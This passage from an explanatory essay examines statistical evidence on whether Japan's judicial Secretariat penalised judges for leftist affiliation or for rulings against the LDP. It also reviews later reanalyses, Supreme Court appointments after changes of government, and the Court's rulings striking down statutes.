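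League members got first postings as good as those of other judges with similar records, which is further evidence that the Secretariat did not screen recruits for their politics before 1969. In the 1980s, however, members held worse posts than comparable colleagues. The coefficient on membership was −0.28, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The coefficient on each additional opinion published per year was 0.19, so membership hurt a judge's postings about as much as publishing one and a half fewer opinions a year, when the average judge published two.

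For one typical judge in the sample, membership would have modestly lowered the expected score for posts, from 1.84 to 1.63, though the equation predicts individual postings poorly. Members were just as likely as other judges to work in the big cities. Ramseyer and Rasmusen suggest that the Secretariat was willing to have leftists in Tokyo but less willing to give them authority over other judges.

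A simple comparison of League members and non-members shows no penalty. A penalty appears only after adjusting for ability. Members had joined the courts younger than their colleagues, so they had probably passed the examination sooner. If that reflects greater ability, members who did only as well as their classmates did worse than their ability would predict. The finding therefore depends heavily on how well age at entry measures ability.

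### Ordinary lawsuits

The 1997 study also covers ordinary rulings against the government. Ramseyer and Rasmusen read the published opinions in labour, administrative, tax and criminal cases by 54 judges who started in 1965, and counted those in which a party opposing the government won at least in part. They then tested whether these counts explained why some judges had better or worse careers than the earlier equations predicted.

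| | Effect on posts in the 1980s | Effect on location in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rulings against the government, 1965–74 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Number of rulings against the government, 1975–84 | −0.11 | −0.21* |
| Any ruling against the government, 1965–74 | +0.18 | −0.21 |
| Any ruling against the government, 1975–84 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Only the effect marked with an asterisk is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. All four estimates for the later decade are negative, but the strongest for posts and the strongest for location come from different ways of counting. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call this a puzzle and suspect noisy data and a small sample.

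Summaries of the study also differ on when a ruling does the most harm to a judge's career. The abstract of a version with 275 judges, by Rasmusen and Ramseyer, reports that the careers of judges who had often ruled against the government early on were still suffering in the 1980s. The table above shows no such effect. The evidence on timing is too inconsistent to support much.

Counting victories is also a problem because people tend to settle lawsuits when they can predict the result, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly the uncertain ones. A government might even save its weakest arguments for the judges friendliest to it, who could then rule against it fairly often. Ramseyer and Rasmusen raise this objection themselves, but say the effect is probably weaker in Japan because the government finds it hard to settle tax disputes and some plaintiffs sue for publicity.

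Tax cases give a clearer result. In *Ramseyer-Rasmusen Judicial Independence Book*, a web page on their research, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2006) summarise a 1999 study of why the tax office wins most of its cases. Ruling for the taxpayer did not hurt judges' careers, but being reversed by a higher court did, whichever side had won in the lower court. Ramseyer and Rasmusen conclude that the government cared more about accurate judging in tax cases than about winning.

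This fits their account of what the LDP needed from the courts. The party did not want to intervene in every tax audit or taxi licence dispute, so it gained from letting citizens sue over them before fairly neutral judges. The tax result also suggests that any general penalty in the 1997 study came from labour, administrative or criminal cases.

Criminal cases fit this pattern less well. The criminal study covers all 321 judges who published an opinion on a criminal case in 1976 or 1979. A judge who sat alone and acquitted the defendant spent an extra year and a half in branch offices over the next ten years. A judge whose acquittal a higher court reversed spent an extra two years there, while a judge whose conviction was reversed suffered no substantial career penalty.

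Ramseyer and Rasmusen think prosecutors are so short of staff that they bring only their strongest cases. If so, an acquittal is more likely to be a mistake than a conviction is, and a Secretariat that cared only about accuracy would look harder at judges who acquit. But that doesn't explain why a mistaken conviction didn't hurt a judge's career. In their 2001 article, they narrow the group of judges who suffered to those who acquitted on formalistic grounds or who acquitted left-wing politicians of breaking campaign rules. Some of the penalty in criminal cases may therefore have been political, but the rest looks like a preference for convictions, which senior judges and prosecutors could share without encouragement from the LDP.

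### Disputes that mattered to the party

Ramseyer and Rasmusen found penalties for judges who ruled against the LDP's position in four kinds of case where the party had a clear stake. The table gives the tobit coefficients for these judges, with the share of the ten years after the ruling as the outcome. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test.

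| Dispute | Judges in the sample | Judges who ruled against the party | Good posts afterwards | Branch offices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on door-to-door canvassing | 46 | 9 | −0.47* (*sokatsu* only) | +0.80* |
| Self-Defense Forces and American bases | 47 | 5 | −0.40* | −0.03 |
| Parliamentary seats, rulings before 1984 | 89 | 7 | −0.24 | +0.61* |
| Injunctions against the national government, 1961–70 (effect of each one) | 130 | 42 | −0.12* | −0.04 |

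Ramseyer and Rasmusen's 1997 study examined cases on the ban on door-to-door canvassing to answer the suggestion that judges were obeying the Ministry of Justice rather than the LDP. The ministry had no reason to care about the ban, whereas the LDP benefited because it had many incumbents. On average, the nine judges who struck down the ban spent half of the next ten years in branch offices, compared with a tenth for the 37 who upheld it.

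These nine judges were already doing badly before the ruling. In the previous ten years they had spent no time as *sokatsu*, while the other judges had spent 12 per cent of theirs in that role, and five of the nine belonged to the League. Their broad score for posts improved after the ruling, from 0.44 to 1.56. Ramseyer and Rasmusen suggest that careers this poor could hardly get worse, but they found a penalty only when they replaced the broad scores with the two narrower measures in the table.

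Ramseyer and Rasmusen found 25 district court opinions on the military, three of which held the Self-Defense Forces or the American bases unconstitutional. The judges responsible for those three lost roughly two and three-quarter years of good posts over the next decade, but they did not spend more time in branch offices. Ramseyer and Rasmusen admit that they have no theory of when the Secretariat would withhold good posts and when it would send a judge to a branch office.

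The apportionment of seats in parliament is a more complicated case because the party's interest changed. In the 1960s the LDP depended on farmers, and as people moved to the cities it gained by leaving rural districts with too many seats. Its leaders later wanted to win urban consumers, but many LDP members held rural seats and resisted reapportionment. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held an allocation unconstitutional in *Kurokawa v. Chiba*, where some votes counted five times as much as others, and it did so again in 1985. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think these rulings helped the leaders against their own members.

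They therefore expected judges to be penalised for striking down an allocation in the early years but not later. The seven judges who did so before 1984 spent about a year and a half longer in branch offices. Those who did so from 1984 onwards faced no detectable penalty, and the average effect over the whole period was close to zero.

Two of these seven judges ruled before 1974, and their coefficient for time in branch offices was 1.36. That is more than the whole decade, which is possible only because tobit coefficients are not bound by the limits of the variable being measured. Ramseyer and Rasmusen do not rely on the estimate because it comes from so few judges, but the two probably account for part of the penalty found for all seven.

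The biggest sample comes from injunctions, which order the government to stop doing something until a lawsuit ends. Ramseyer and Rasmusen studied all the published cases from 1961 to 1970 in which somebody asked for one. Judges spent about seven fewer months in good posts over the next ten years for each injunction they granted against the national government. They spent about eight fewer months in branch offices, and some extra time in good posts, for each one they refused. Granting or refusing an injunction against a local government made no difference.

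The LDP had lost control of many local governments by then, and in 1975 only one mayor in eight ran solely on its ticket, so it had little reason to punish judges who obstructed them. This contrast is some of the best evidence in the studies, because a Secretariat that simply disliked judges who interfered with elected officials should have punished both kinds of injunction. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also note that courts later granted far fewer injunctions, with only 20 district court opinions granting them between 1971 and 1980. They think the punishments had deterred judges, though weaker requests could also explain some of the fall.

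### Promotion of League members

The most directly challenged claim is about judges' pay. Because salaries are confidential, Ramseyer and Rasmusen used the number of years judges took to reach their first *sokatsu* post as an indirect measure of pay. According to some observers, a judge can become *sokatsu* only after reaching step 3 of the pay scale, which paid 912,000 yen a month in 1989, compared with 494,000 at step 8.

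Their sample has 501 judges who joined the judiciary between 1959 and 1968, of whom 140 had belonged to the League. Members reached the post about eleven months later than non-members with similar backgrounds. The difference disappeared when they used logarithms of the waiting time, and they suggest that a few members with very long waits may account for the difference.

Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015), in *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, object to how this comparison treats judges who never became *sokatsu*. Some judges die or resign first, some have not yet served long enough, and some would never get the post however long they stayed. Ramseyer and Rasmusen left out 164 judges who quit or died without the post before about the twentieth year of their careers. They kept 83 who left later without it, and counted the year each one left as the year of promotion.

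They argue that this choice favours the other side. A judge who resigned in the 25th year would have waited at least 25 years for promotion, so counting 25 understates the wait. League members made up 34 per cent of these 83 judges but only 28 per cent of the sample. By those figures, about 20 per cent of members' waiting times and 15 per cent of non-members' end at resignation or death rather than promotion.

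But counting resignations as promotions can also create a delay that no judge experienced. In an invented example, two groups have ten judges each, and everyone who becomes *sokatsu* does so in year 21. One judge in the first group and three in the second resign in year 31 without the post. This method gives an average wait of 22 years in the first group and 24 in the second, although the promoted judges in both groups waited equally long and the second group simply had fewer of them.

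Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. In a simple version, let *h*(*t*) be the chance that a judge becomes *sokatsu* in year *t*, given that he has not done so before. The chance of reaching the end of year *t* without the post is then

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

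A judge who leaves in year 25 without becoming *sokatsu* counts as not having received the post by then, so the model needs no invented promotion date. If only a share *q* of judges would ever get the post, the chance of still being without it after *t* years is 1 − *q* + *q* × *S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) is the chance for those who would eventually get it. This is called a split-population model, and it estimates separately whether a judge would ever become *sokatsu* and how long it would take. Fukumoto and Masuyama also allow for judges who enter the data partway through their careers.

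They combine this with matching, comparing each League member with non-members who have similar recorded backgrounds. Matching relies less than ordinary regression on assumptions about how each control affects the result, but it is no better at handling unrecorded differences. Using a corrected version of the same data, they conclude that the Secretariat did not discriminate against leftist judges in the timing of promotion.

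Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026) used the same family of models to estimate the yearly chance that a US district judge would move up to a court of appeals, based on more than 36,000 judge-years since 1930. Political agreement between the judge and the president had a strong influence. The consequences for judges differ from those in Japan, though, because an American judge who misses promotion stays in the same court at the same salary.

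Fukumoto and Masuyama's result removes the main support for the claim that League members climbed the pay scale more slowly. It concerns when judges became *sokatsu*, so it does not contradict the 1997 finding that members held worse posts in the 1980s, though that finding was barely statistically significant. The reanalysis also does not affect the evidence on rulings, because it examines League membership in the 1960s, not how judges decided cases.

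### How far small samples can go

The evidence on rulings is limited because few judges openly defied the LDP. The result on the military rests on only five judges, and the one on parliamentary seats on only seven. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to find a significant result. If they had counted differences in either direction, the probability of a chance result would be about 8 per cent for the military cases, 9 per cent for injunctions and 3 per cent for seats. Only the result on seats would then meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

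They also checked each result in three ways, by dropping the three judges whom the equation fitted worst and by using two forms of logarithm. The result on seats before 1984 passed all three checks, but the result on the military failed one. For injunctions, at least one finding on good posts changed when they used logarithms.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's strongest reply is that the same pattern appears in every kind of case they examined. For each of the three kinds in their 2001 article, they tested good posts and branch offices, and at least one of the two showed a penalty. If rulings had no effect, chance would produce at least one penalty about 10 per cent of the time for a single kind of case, but only about 0.1 per cent of the time for all three. That calculation assumes that the three kinds are independent and that no failed tests went unreported. The kinds overlap a little. Fukushima's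 1969 order against the missile base, for example, was both an injunction against the national government and a ruling on Article 9.

The other difficulty is that judges chose how to rule. Local courts generally assign cases by fixed rules, so a judge could not easily seek out a controversial one. But the judges who ruled against the government may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, as the canvassing cases suggest. Ramseyer and Rasmusen answer that their controls for earlier posts catch most such differences. A hidden trait would bias their results only if it began to harm a judge's career at about the time of the ruling.

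A judge who has just learned that the Secretariat has a low opinion of him may decide that he has little left to lose and write the opinion he believes in. His later postings would then be poor because of the Secretariat's low opinion, not because of the ruling, and his earlier postings would not reveal this.

The studies probably also understate the penalties. Dissents on lower-court panels are secret, so the studies have to treat a judge who dissented as if he had agreed. Other judges know who dissented, and if the Secretariat spared the dissenters, the average penalty for the whole panel is smaller than the penalty for the judges who supported the ruling.

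The studies also depend on some judges being willing to accept harm to their careers. If every judge had expected punishment and cared only about promotion, none would have ruled against the party and there would be nothing to measure. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the 1960s and 1970s are useful because judges could not yet be sure they would be punished, and because a few would have ruled the same way even if they had been sure.

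### The party or the senior judges

Even if the penalties are real, they do not show whose wishes the Secretariat was enforcing. Ramseyer and Rasmusen concede that the LDP governed throughout these years, so they cannot distinguish penalties for opposing the LDP from penalties for opposing whoever was in power.

They see the cases on parliamentary seats as the best evidence of the party's influence. Cautious conservatives running the Secretariat might well have disliked judges who attacked the military, but it is harder to see why they would punish judges for ruling against rural overrepresentation and then stop when the LDP's leaders changed their minds.

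But the Supreme Court also changed its position. Ramseyer and Rasmusen divide early cases from later ones at 1974 and 1984, the dates of the two lower-court rulings that led to the Supreme Court's decisions, and have no separate measure of when the party's leaders changed course. A judge who struck down an allocation in 1970 opposed both the party and the Supreme Court, while one who did so in 1986 had the Court's support and probably that of the party's leaders.

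The 2001 article comes close to comparing judges who defied precedent in the LDP's favour with judges who defied it against the party's interests. Judges whom the Supreme Court reversed for striking down an allocation spent more time in branch offices, while those it reversed for upholding one faced no significant penalty. But rulings of the second kind make up 1 per cent of the 97 observations, so that group appears to consist of a single judge, and the comparison shows almost nothing.

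The contrast between national and local injunctions rules out a general dislike of bold judges, but senior judges may still have respected the national ministries for their own reasons. That possibility is close to David Law's explanation of the Supreme Court's caution.

Some people who read early drafts of the 1997 study said that the Secretariat's judges sincerely wanted to keep politicians out of the courts, and did so partly by punishing colleagues whose rulings the ruling party hated. Ramseyer and Rasmusen accept this and say it is consistent with their own argument, because the party's threat to intervene still made the Secretariat act. Haley would call the same conduct self-defence, and the career records would look the same under either interpretation.

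The two accounts have different implications if the party's power to intervene weakens, because senior judges would then have less need to punish rulings that angered it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that the way courts promoted judges changed surprisingly little after the LDP's defeat in 1993.

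## Whether the courts changed when the party's hold on power weakened

The LDP's defeat in 1993 allows a test of the argument on years that were not used to develop it. If Japanese judges were dependent because the party expected to keep winning, they should have become more independent once it could no longer expect that. Ramseyer and Rasmusen had ended their earlier studies before the defeat, and about a decade later they returned to the same career records to see what had happened since.

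The party led the government again from 1996, but it needed partners and did not win an outright majority at a lower-house election until 2005. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that this insecurity could have reduced both its wish to control judges and its ability to do so. They looked for three changes:

- **Younger Supreme Court justices.** These would stay on the Court after the government that chose them had lost office.
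- **More justices from the universities and the bar.** Lawyers with opposition sympathies had tended to avoid the judiciary, so a government that wanted different justices would have looked elsewhere.
- **Different careers in the lower courts.** A government that wanted other policies would have promoted other judges, and one that wanted freer judges would have weakened the Secretariat's control over all of them.

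### The Supreme Court after 1993

Morihiro Hosokawa appointed four justices, at an average age of 64.8, and the Socialist Tomiichi Murayama appointed five, at 62.6. The LDP's appointees in the previous ten years had averaged 64.3. *Predicting Court Outcomes Through Political Preferences* (Ramseyer 2009) gives averages of 63.0 for Hosokawa and 62.2 for Murayama, mainly because it lists one justice, Shigeharu Negishi, as five years younger. Both studies put all nine at 60 or older when appointed, and all had left the Court by 2005. John Roberts was 50 when he became US Chief Justice that year.

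All nine of Hosokawa's and Murayama's appointees replaced someone from the same branch of the legal profession or public service. Each prime minister chose only one career judge, whereas career judges had made up more than 40 per cent of the LDP's earlier appointees. Only three of the nine came from the bar, and none was a law professor. The remaining four were two prosecutors, a diplomat and a former labour ministry official.

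The custom of reserving seats survives even when a particular seat passes from one profession to another. In 1971, Prime Minister Sato's cabinet gave a lawyer's seat to the prosecutor Buichi Amano. When Amano retired in 1978, another prosecutor succeeded him within two days, and a third followed in 1984. A career judge took the seat in 1988, but three months later the prime minister gave the next vacancy to a prosecutor, which restored the balance.

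The only career judge Murayama appointed to the Supreme Court was Masao Fujii, a former member of the Young Jurists League who had resigned from it at once. His appointment is weak evidence of a move to the left, because he was already chief judge of the Osaka High Court when Murayama took office.

New justices might have had similar careers to the old ones and still voted differently. Ramseyer reasoned that justices, unlike lower-court judges, have no career left to protect and can follow their convictions. In the United States, the party of the president who appointed a federal judge helps predict how the judge votes in political cases. If Hosokawa and Murayama had chosen justices for their politics, their appointees' opinions should have differed from those of the LDP's appointees. To test this, Ramseyer counted the opinions that justices appointed between 1983 and 1995 wrote in their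 first three years.

| Appointed by | Justices | Average dissents | Average concurring opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP prime ministers | 28 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Hosokawa | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Murayama | 5 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The differences are small, and none is statistically significant. A justice's former profession mattered more. Former practising lawyers wrote 2.38 dissents on average, former judges 0.75 and former prosecutors 0.40.

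Ramseyer also examined twelve full-Court cases from 1993 to 2002 in which at least one justice wrote separately. The LDP's appointees regularly split, as did those of Hosokawa and Murayama. Hosokawa and Murayama's appointees were no more likely to agree with one another than with the LDP's, and the correlation was 0.23 for both comparisons.

Justices on the Court dissent so rarely that these comparisons rest on little data. In 2000 only ten of its 174 published decisions included a dissent. Ramseyer suggests that justices may trade votes in private, which would hide their disagreements. He concludes that the two prime ministers did not choose justices with different politics. His results cannot show whether they never tried to, or whether senior judges and bar leaders gave them the same kind of candidates as before.

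### Careers in the lower courts

For the lower courts, Ramseyer and Rasmusen compared judges who had reached the same stage of their careers before and after 1993. Judges who started in 1958, for example, were in their 25th to 35th years between 1983 and 1993, and those who started in 1968 reached that stage between 1993 and 2003. They added some judges from neighbouring years to include more League members. In simplified form, their equation is

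later posts = *a* + *B*₁ × League member + *B*₂ × (League member after 1993) + *B*₃ × controls + *e*.

*B*₁ estimates the penalty for membership before 1993, and *B*₂ estimates how much the penalty changed afterwards. If the LDP's defeat had ended discrimination against former members, *B*₂ would be positive and about as large as the original penalty.

| Stage of career | Effect of membership on time in administrative posts | Effect on time in branch offices |
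|---|---|---|
| Years 5–15 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Years 15–25 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Years 25–35 | −0.18 | +0.10 |

The figures are shares of a decade, so −0.18 means about 1.75 fewer years in administrative posts. For this last stage *B*₂ was only 0.03, or about three months. Ramseyer and Rasmusen infer that neither a Socialist prime minister nor the LDP's new insecurity helped judges who had joined the League 25 years earlier.

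That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimate comes from 134 judges, and the 1.75-year penalty is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The reported statistics imply a margin of error for *B*₂ of about two and a half years either way, so the penalty could have disappeared or more than doubled after 1993 without the study detecting it. The simple averages do show a narrower gap after 1993. Before then, members spent 50 per cent of the decade in administrative posts and non-members 69 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 48 and 60 per cent.

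Past penalties could also have kept the gap open. After 25 years of weaker postings, a League member would have had a weaker record in 1993 than an equally able colleague, so a Secretariat that no longer cared about politics might still have preferred the colleague. Ramseyer and Rasmusen explain the gap differently, arguing that joining the League when young is a sign of lifelong left-wing opinions.

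The study covers League membership and signs of ability but not how judges ruled, so it does not show whether judges who decided cases against the party's interests after 1993 were still penalized.

The Secretariat ran the same system after 1993, and ability continued to matter in much the same way. Judges who had begun at the Tokyo District Court spent nearly two more years than others in administrative posts between the fifth and fifteenth years of their careers, and this advantage did not change.

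### Who joined and who left

The defeat might have affected the courts by changing who chose to become or remain a judge, even if the Secretariat changed nothing. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2006), in *Managed Courts under Unstable Political Environments*, argue that the LDP's insecurity made a judicial career riskier for the conservative lawyers who had tended to prefer it. The career did not become much safer for left-wing lawyers, because the LDP might return and judges from its long rule still ran the Secretariat. Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore expected fewer able recruits and more early resignations.

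Ramseyer and Rasmusen compared all 2,502 judges hired between 1971 and 2001 with a sample of 1,605 lawyers. Tokyo University graduates fell from about 26 to 21 per cent of new judges after 1993, while their share of new lawyers rose from 17 to 24 per cent. Kyoto University's share of new judges fell from 9 per cent to less than 1. After adjusting for judges' starting pay and Japan's foreign trade, which creates work for the best-paying Tokyo law firms, they still found that graduates of both universities had become less likely to choose to become judges.

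Politics explains at most part of this change. Kyoto's share had already fallen below 1 per cent in 1991 and 1992, when the LDP was still in office. The courts were also hiring more judges each year, so they had to accept candidates they would once have rejected. When Ramseyer and Rasmusen counted only the fifty judges with the best examination records in each year, the fall among Tokyo graduates shrank by more than half. Judges hired after 1993 had not failed the entrance examination more often than earlier ones.

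The evidence on resignations depends heavily on how it is analyzed. Early resignations became less common after 1993, but the courts were growing, which improved the prospects of judges who stayed. After adjusting for the number of judges, Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that the risk of resignation had risen. Abler judges were no more likely to leave than others. Resignations had begun to increase in the late 1980s, when an economic boom made private practice lucrative and nobody foresaw the LDP's defeat. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call their evidence only mildly supportive.

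### Why so little changed

The simplest explanation for why the courts changed so little is lack of time. Hosokawa's and Murayama's appointees did not make up a majority of the Supreme Court until September 1995, and the first Chief Justice appointed in this period took office that November. The LDP regained the prime ministership two months later. Ramseyer adds that Hosokawa was a former LDP politician with no strong quarrel with its policies. Murayama may have wanted change but depended on the LDP, which had won 223 lower-house seats in 1993 to his party's 70. All three of his justice ministers were LDP politicians.

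Lack of time explains the reformers' record but not the LDP's. After 1996 the party had reason to fear another defeat, and it could have protected judges by ordinary statute, because the constitution does not require the Secretariat to move judges every three years. The Diet could have appointed them to fixed courts or, as Ramseyer and Rasmusen note, raised their retirement age to 120, which would have given them life tenure in practice.

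One possibility is that the LDP did not trust its rivals to leave judges independent if they took power. Ramseyer and Rasmusen illustrate this with invented payoffs. With managed judges, the governing party gets 10 and the opposition gets 0. With independent judges who follow the law, the governing party gets 8 and the opposition gets 6. If two parties each govern half the time, each averages 5 under managed courts and 7 under independent ones. Managed courts can still last because each party expects the other to manage them. This explanation is hard to refute, since the model also allows courts to become independent if the parties' expectations change.

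The LDP may also never have become insecure enough to benefit from independent courts. With these payoffs, as in the earlier example with *b* = 3, a party benefits from them only if it is out of office more than a quarter of the time. Between August 1993 and the end of 2026 the LDP was out of office for about four years in 33, or one year in eight, so on these numbers it was still better off with managed courts. This defends the theory, but it also makes the 1993 defeat a weaker test of it, because the theory may not have predicted much change.

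Ramseyer and Rasmusen suggest that the LDP may also have been satisfied with the existing system. The Supreme Court was conservative and kept the lower courts in line, so leaving the system alone might have kept the judiciary conservative even under another government. If the LDP had started appointing justices at 50, its rivals might have done the same.

Ramseyer's most generous reading of the reformers is that they expected two parties to alternate in power from then on and deliberately kept politics out of appointments, hoping the LDP would later do the same. Nobody has found evidence that they had such a plan.

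Haley's theory of judicial self-government explains the continuity most directly. If senior judges manage careers and the professions choose their own nominees, a new prime minister should make little difference. The party-control theory can also explain the continuity, but only with added assumptions, such as a short interval, a weak coalition or distrust between parties. The evidence favours Haley's theory, but only modestly. For example, if the chance of seeing no change was 95 per cent under self-government and 70 per cent under party control, a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely would then put the chance of self-government at about 58 per cent.

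### The defence of managed courts

Governments of every party may also have kept the system because it worked well in ordinary cases. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that judges, like other employees, work harder when someone notices and rewards their effort. The United States has about 27,000 judges and magistrates, while Japan, with half the population, has barely 3,000. Even so, Japanese courts decide 55 per cent of their cases within a year, compared with 65 per cent in American federal trial courts, and they are much faster than many American state courts.

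They attribute these results mainly to predictability. The Secretariat rewards judges who decide similar cases alike, so the two sides in a dispute can usually guess what a court would do. Suppose someone claims 10 million yen and a trial would cost each side 1 million. If the claimant sees a 70 per cent chance of winning, he expects to gain 6 million from a trial after costs. If the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 40 per cent, he expects to lose 5 million and will offer no more than that, so they go to court. If predictable courts brought the two estimates to 60 and 50 per cent, the claimant would accept as little as 5 million and the defendant would pay up to 6 million, so they could settle and avoid the cost of a trial.

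Ramseyer and Rasmusen admit that this part of their argument goes beyond their data. Japan also had few lawyers, because for decades the state admitted only about 500 people a year to legal training, and the shortage alone would have kept many disputes out of court.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's defence of the system's political side is weaker. They argue that parties win competitive elections by giving voters what they want, so judges who follow the majority party usually give voters what they want too. That reasoning fails in cases about elections, because a party that benefits from an unequal allocation of seats can govern without the support of most voters, and judges who protect the allocation help it do so. Ramseyer and Rasmusen acknowledge that election law was an exception to the LDP's generally light control.

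They also doubt that independent judges would do much for unpopular minorities. If the majority party will not protect a group in the legislature, they see little reason to expect the judges it appoints to do so in court. Japanese courts have since provided some evidence on this.

### From the Democratic Party government to 2026

The Democratic Party of Japan's government, from September 2009 to December 2012, is a better test than the coalitions of the 1990s because it did not depend on the LDP and had more than three years to fill vacancies. Its prime ministers appointed ten of the fifteen Supreme Court justices, all ten in their sixties. The career judges, lawyers and prosecutors they appointed each succeeded someone from the same profession, and one professor, Kiyoko Okabe, succeeded another, Tokiyasu Fujita.

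The rival Democratic Party held office for years and received the same kind of nominees as the LDP, which is some evidence against party control. The test is incomplete, however, because the Democratic Party never appointed a Chief Justice. Hironobu Takesaki, whom an LDP cabinet had chosen in 2008, stayed until 2014, so the person supervising the Secretariat did not change. Shinzo Abe's LDP government then replaced Takesaki with Itsuro Terada, a career judge whom the Democratic Party had put on the Court. A prime minister who put political loyalty first would probably not have chosen Terada unless he thought the two parties' appointees were much alike.

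A vote in December 2015 slightly extends Ramseyer's comparison, and the appointing party again did not predict how justices voted. The Court upheld, by ten votes to five, the rule that a married couple must share one surname, which conservatives in the LDP strongly support. Democratic Party cabinets had appointed seven of the fifteen justices and LDP cabinets eight. The five who thought the rule unconstitutional were two Democratic Party appointees and three LDP appointees, and they included all three women on the Court.

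In 2017, when the LDP was winning election after election, Abe's cabinet tested the custom of reserved seats. It appointed Atsushi Yamaguchi, a criminal law professor who had registered as a lawyer only the year before, and counted him among the justices from the bar. Critics saw this as taking a seat from practising lawyers. Like the Cabinet's rejection of the bar's list in 1973, the appointment came when the party was secure. But it concerned a single seat, and nobody has shown that Yamaguchi was chosen for his politics.

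The LDP's loss of its majorities in 2024 and 2025 had no visible effect on appointments. Four justices retired between the October 2024 election and autumn 2026. They were two practising lawyers, a professor and a prosecutor, and their successors had the same backgrounds. In autumn 2026 the Court had six career judges, and its youngest member was 62. Chief Justice Yukihiko Imasaki will turn 70 in November 2027. If Sanae Takaichi's government is still in office, it will have a stronger position in the lower house when it chooses his successor than any LDP government had before 1993.

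### Laws the Supreme Court has struck down

Rulings against the government are a more direct sign of judicial independence than appointments and postings. Between 1973 and July 2024, the Supreme Court held provisions of national statutes unconstitutional thirteen times.

| Date | What the Court struck down | Right at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 1973 | Harsher punishment for killing a parent or other ancestor | Equality |
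| 30 April 1975 | Minimum distances between pharmacies | Freedom of occupation |
| 14 April 1976 | Allocation of lower-house seats | Equal votes |
| 17 July 1985 | Allocation of lower-house seats | Equal votes |
| 22 April 1987 | Limits on dividing jointly owned forest | Property |
| 11 September 2002 | Limits on the state's liability for mishandled registered mail | Compensation from the state |
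| 14 September 2005 | Limits on voting by citizens living abroad | Voting |
| 4 June 2008 | Refusal of nationality to some children of unmarried Japanese fathers and foreign mothers | Equality |
| 4 September 2013 | Half-shares of inheritance for children born outside marriage | Equality |
| 16 December 2015 | Ban on women remarrying within six months of divorce, beyond the first 100 days | Equality |
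| 25 May 2022 | Exclusion of citizens abroad from the vote on dismissing justices | Voting |
| 25 October 2023 | Sterilisation as a condition of changing legal gender | Freedom from bodily intrusion |
| 3 July 2024 | Forced sterilisation under the former Eugenic Protection Act | Freedom from bodily intrusion, equality |

The Court made five of these rulings in its first 55 years and eight in the next 22. The total is still small by international standards, but the rate has risen about fourfold.

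Rulings striking down statutes became more common after the LDP lost its secure hold on power in 1993, as the theory would predict, but their pace has not closely followed the party's strength since then. The Court struck down no statute while the Democratic Party was in office. Five of the eight recent rulings came after the LDP returned to power in December 2012, and three came between 2022 and 2024, when LDP governments had appointed every justice. If insecurity had been the main cause, the pace should have slowed during Abe's long run of election victories, but it slowed only between 2015 and 2022.

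Most of the recent rulings did the party little harm. The Diet changed the laws on mail, overseas voting, nationality, inheritance, remarriage and the vote on justices within a year of each decision. Some LDP conservatives resented the inheritance ruling, but the Diet amended the law three months later. None of these provisions helped the LDP win elections or affected the military. The rulings are consistent with a party that controls the courts only on issues it cares about, but also with independent courts.

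The sterilisation rulings were a bigger setback for the government. In the 2023 case, a transgender woman wanted to change her legal gender without an operation. All fifteen justices held that the law could not require sterilisation for this change, although a smaller panel of the Court had accepted the requirement in 2019. Many conservatives in the LDP wanted to keep the requirement.

The 2024 case concerned the Eugenic Protection Act, which the Diet had passed in 1948 to prevent the birth of what the law called "inferior" descendants. Doctors sterilised about 25,000 people under the act, about 16,500 of them without their consent, before the Diet removed its eugenic provisions in 1996. The government argued that the victims had sued after the twenty-year legal limit, but the Court unanimously rejected that defence as an abuse of rights. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologised to the victims,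 and in October 2024 the Diet passed a law that pays each of them 15 million yen, compared with 3.2 million under an earlier scheme.

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling for people sterilized under the Eugenic Protection Act is the best counterexample to Ramseyer and Rasmusen's doubt that a majority party's appointees would protect a group the party had neglected. The victims were mostly disabled people with little political influence, and every justice who ruled for them was an LDP appointee. The ruling is weaker evidence of independence from the party, because the Act was older than the LDP, no major politician still defended it, and the government mainly wanted to limit the cost.

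### Where the party has more at stake

The party has a larger stake in how parliamentary seats are allocated. In 2011, 2013 and 2015 the Supreme Court found the lower-house allocation to be in "a state of unconstitutionality", meaning that votes were too unequal but the Diet had not yet had a reasonable time to correct this. The elections stood, so these rulings are not in the list above.

Lower-court judges had gone further. In March 2013, three months after the December 2012 election returned the LDP to power, the Hiroshima High Court and its Okayama branch declared some of the results invalid. No Japanese court had annulled a general election result on this ground before. The Supreme Court overturned both rulings that November. The High Court decisions show that some senior judges were willing to challenge the party over its own seats, while the Supreme Court pressed the Diet for reform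 but left the government in place.

Same-sex marriage now offers another test. The civil code does not allow it, Takaichi opposes it, and defending the traditional family is a central cause for the LDP's conservative wing. Couples began suing in several cities in 2019, and in March 2021 the Sapporo District Court became the first to hold the law unconstitutional. The high courts in Sapporo (March 2024), Tokyo (October 2024), Fukuoka (December 2024), and Nagoya and Osaka (both March 2025) then held that the law's failure to provide for same-sex couples was unconstitutional. In November 2025 another panel of the Tokyo High Court upheld the law. None of the six panels awarded damages, and none could order the authorities to register a marriage.

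No Supreme Court precedent required the high court judges to reach these decisions, and many people in the governing party were known to oppose them. That is hard to explain if everyone in the judiciary anticipates the party's preferences. But polls have shown majority support for same-sex marriage, so the rulings may reflect public opinion as much as independence. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the appeals by the end of 2025. A decision for the couples would carry more weight than the five high court rulings because it would bind the government, but the Court could also find a violation and leave the remedy to the Diet, as it did with the apportionment of seats.

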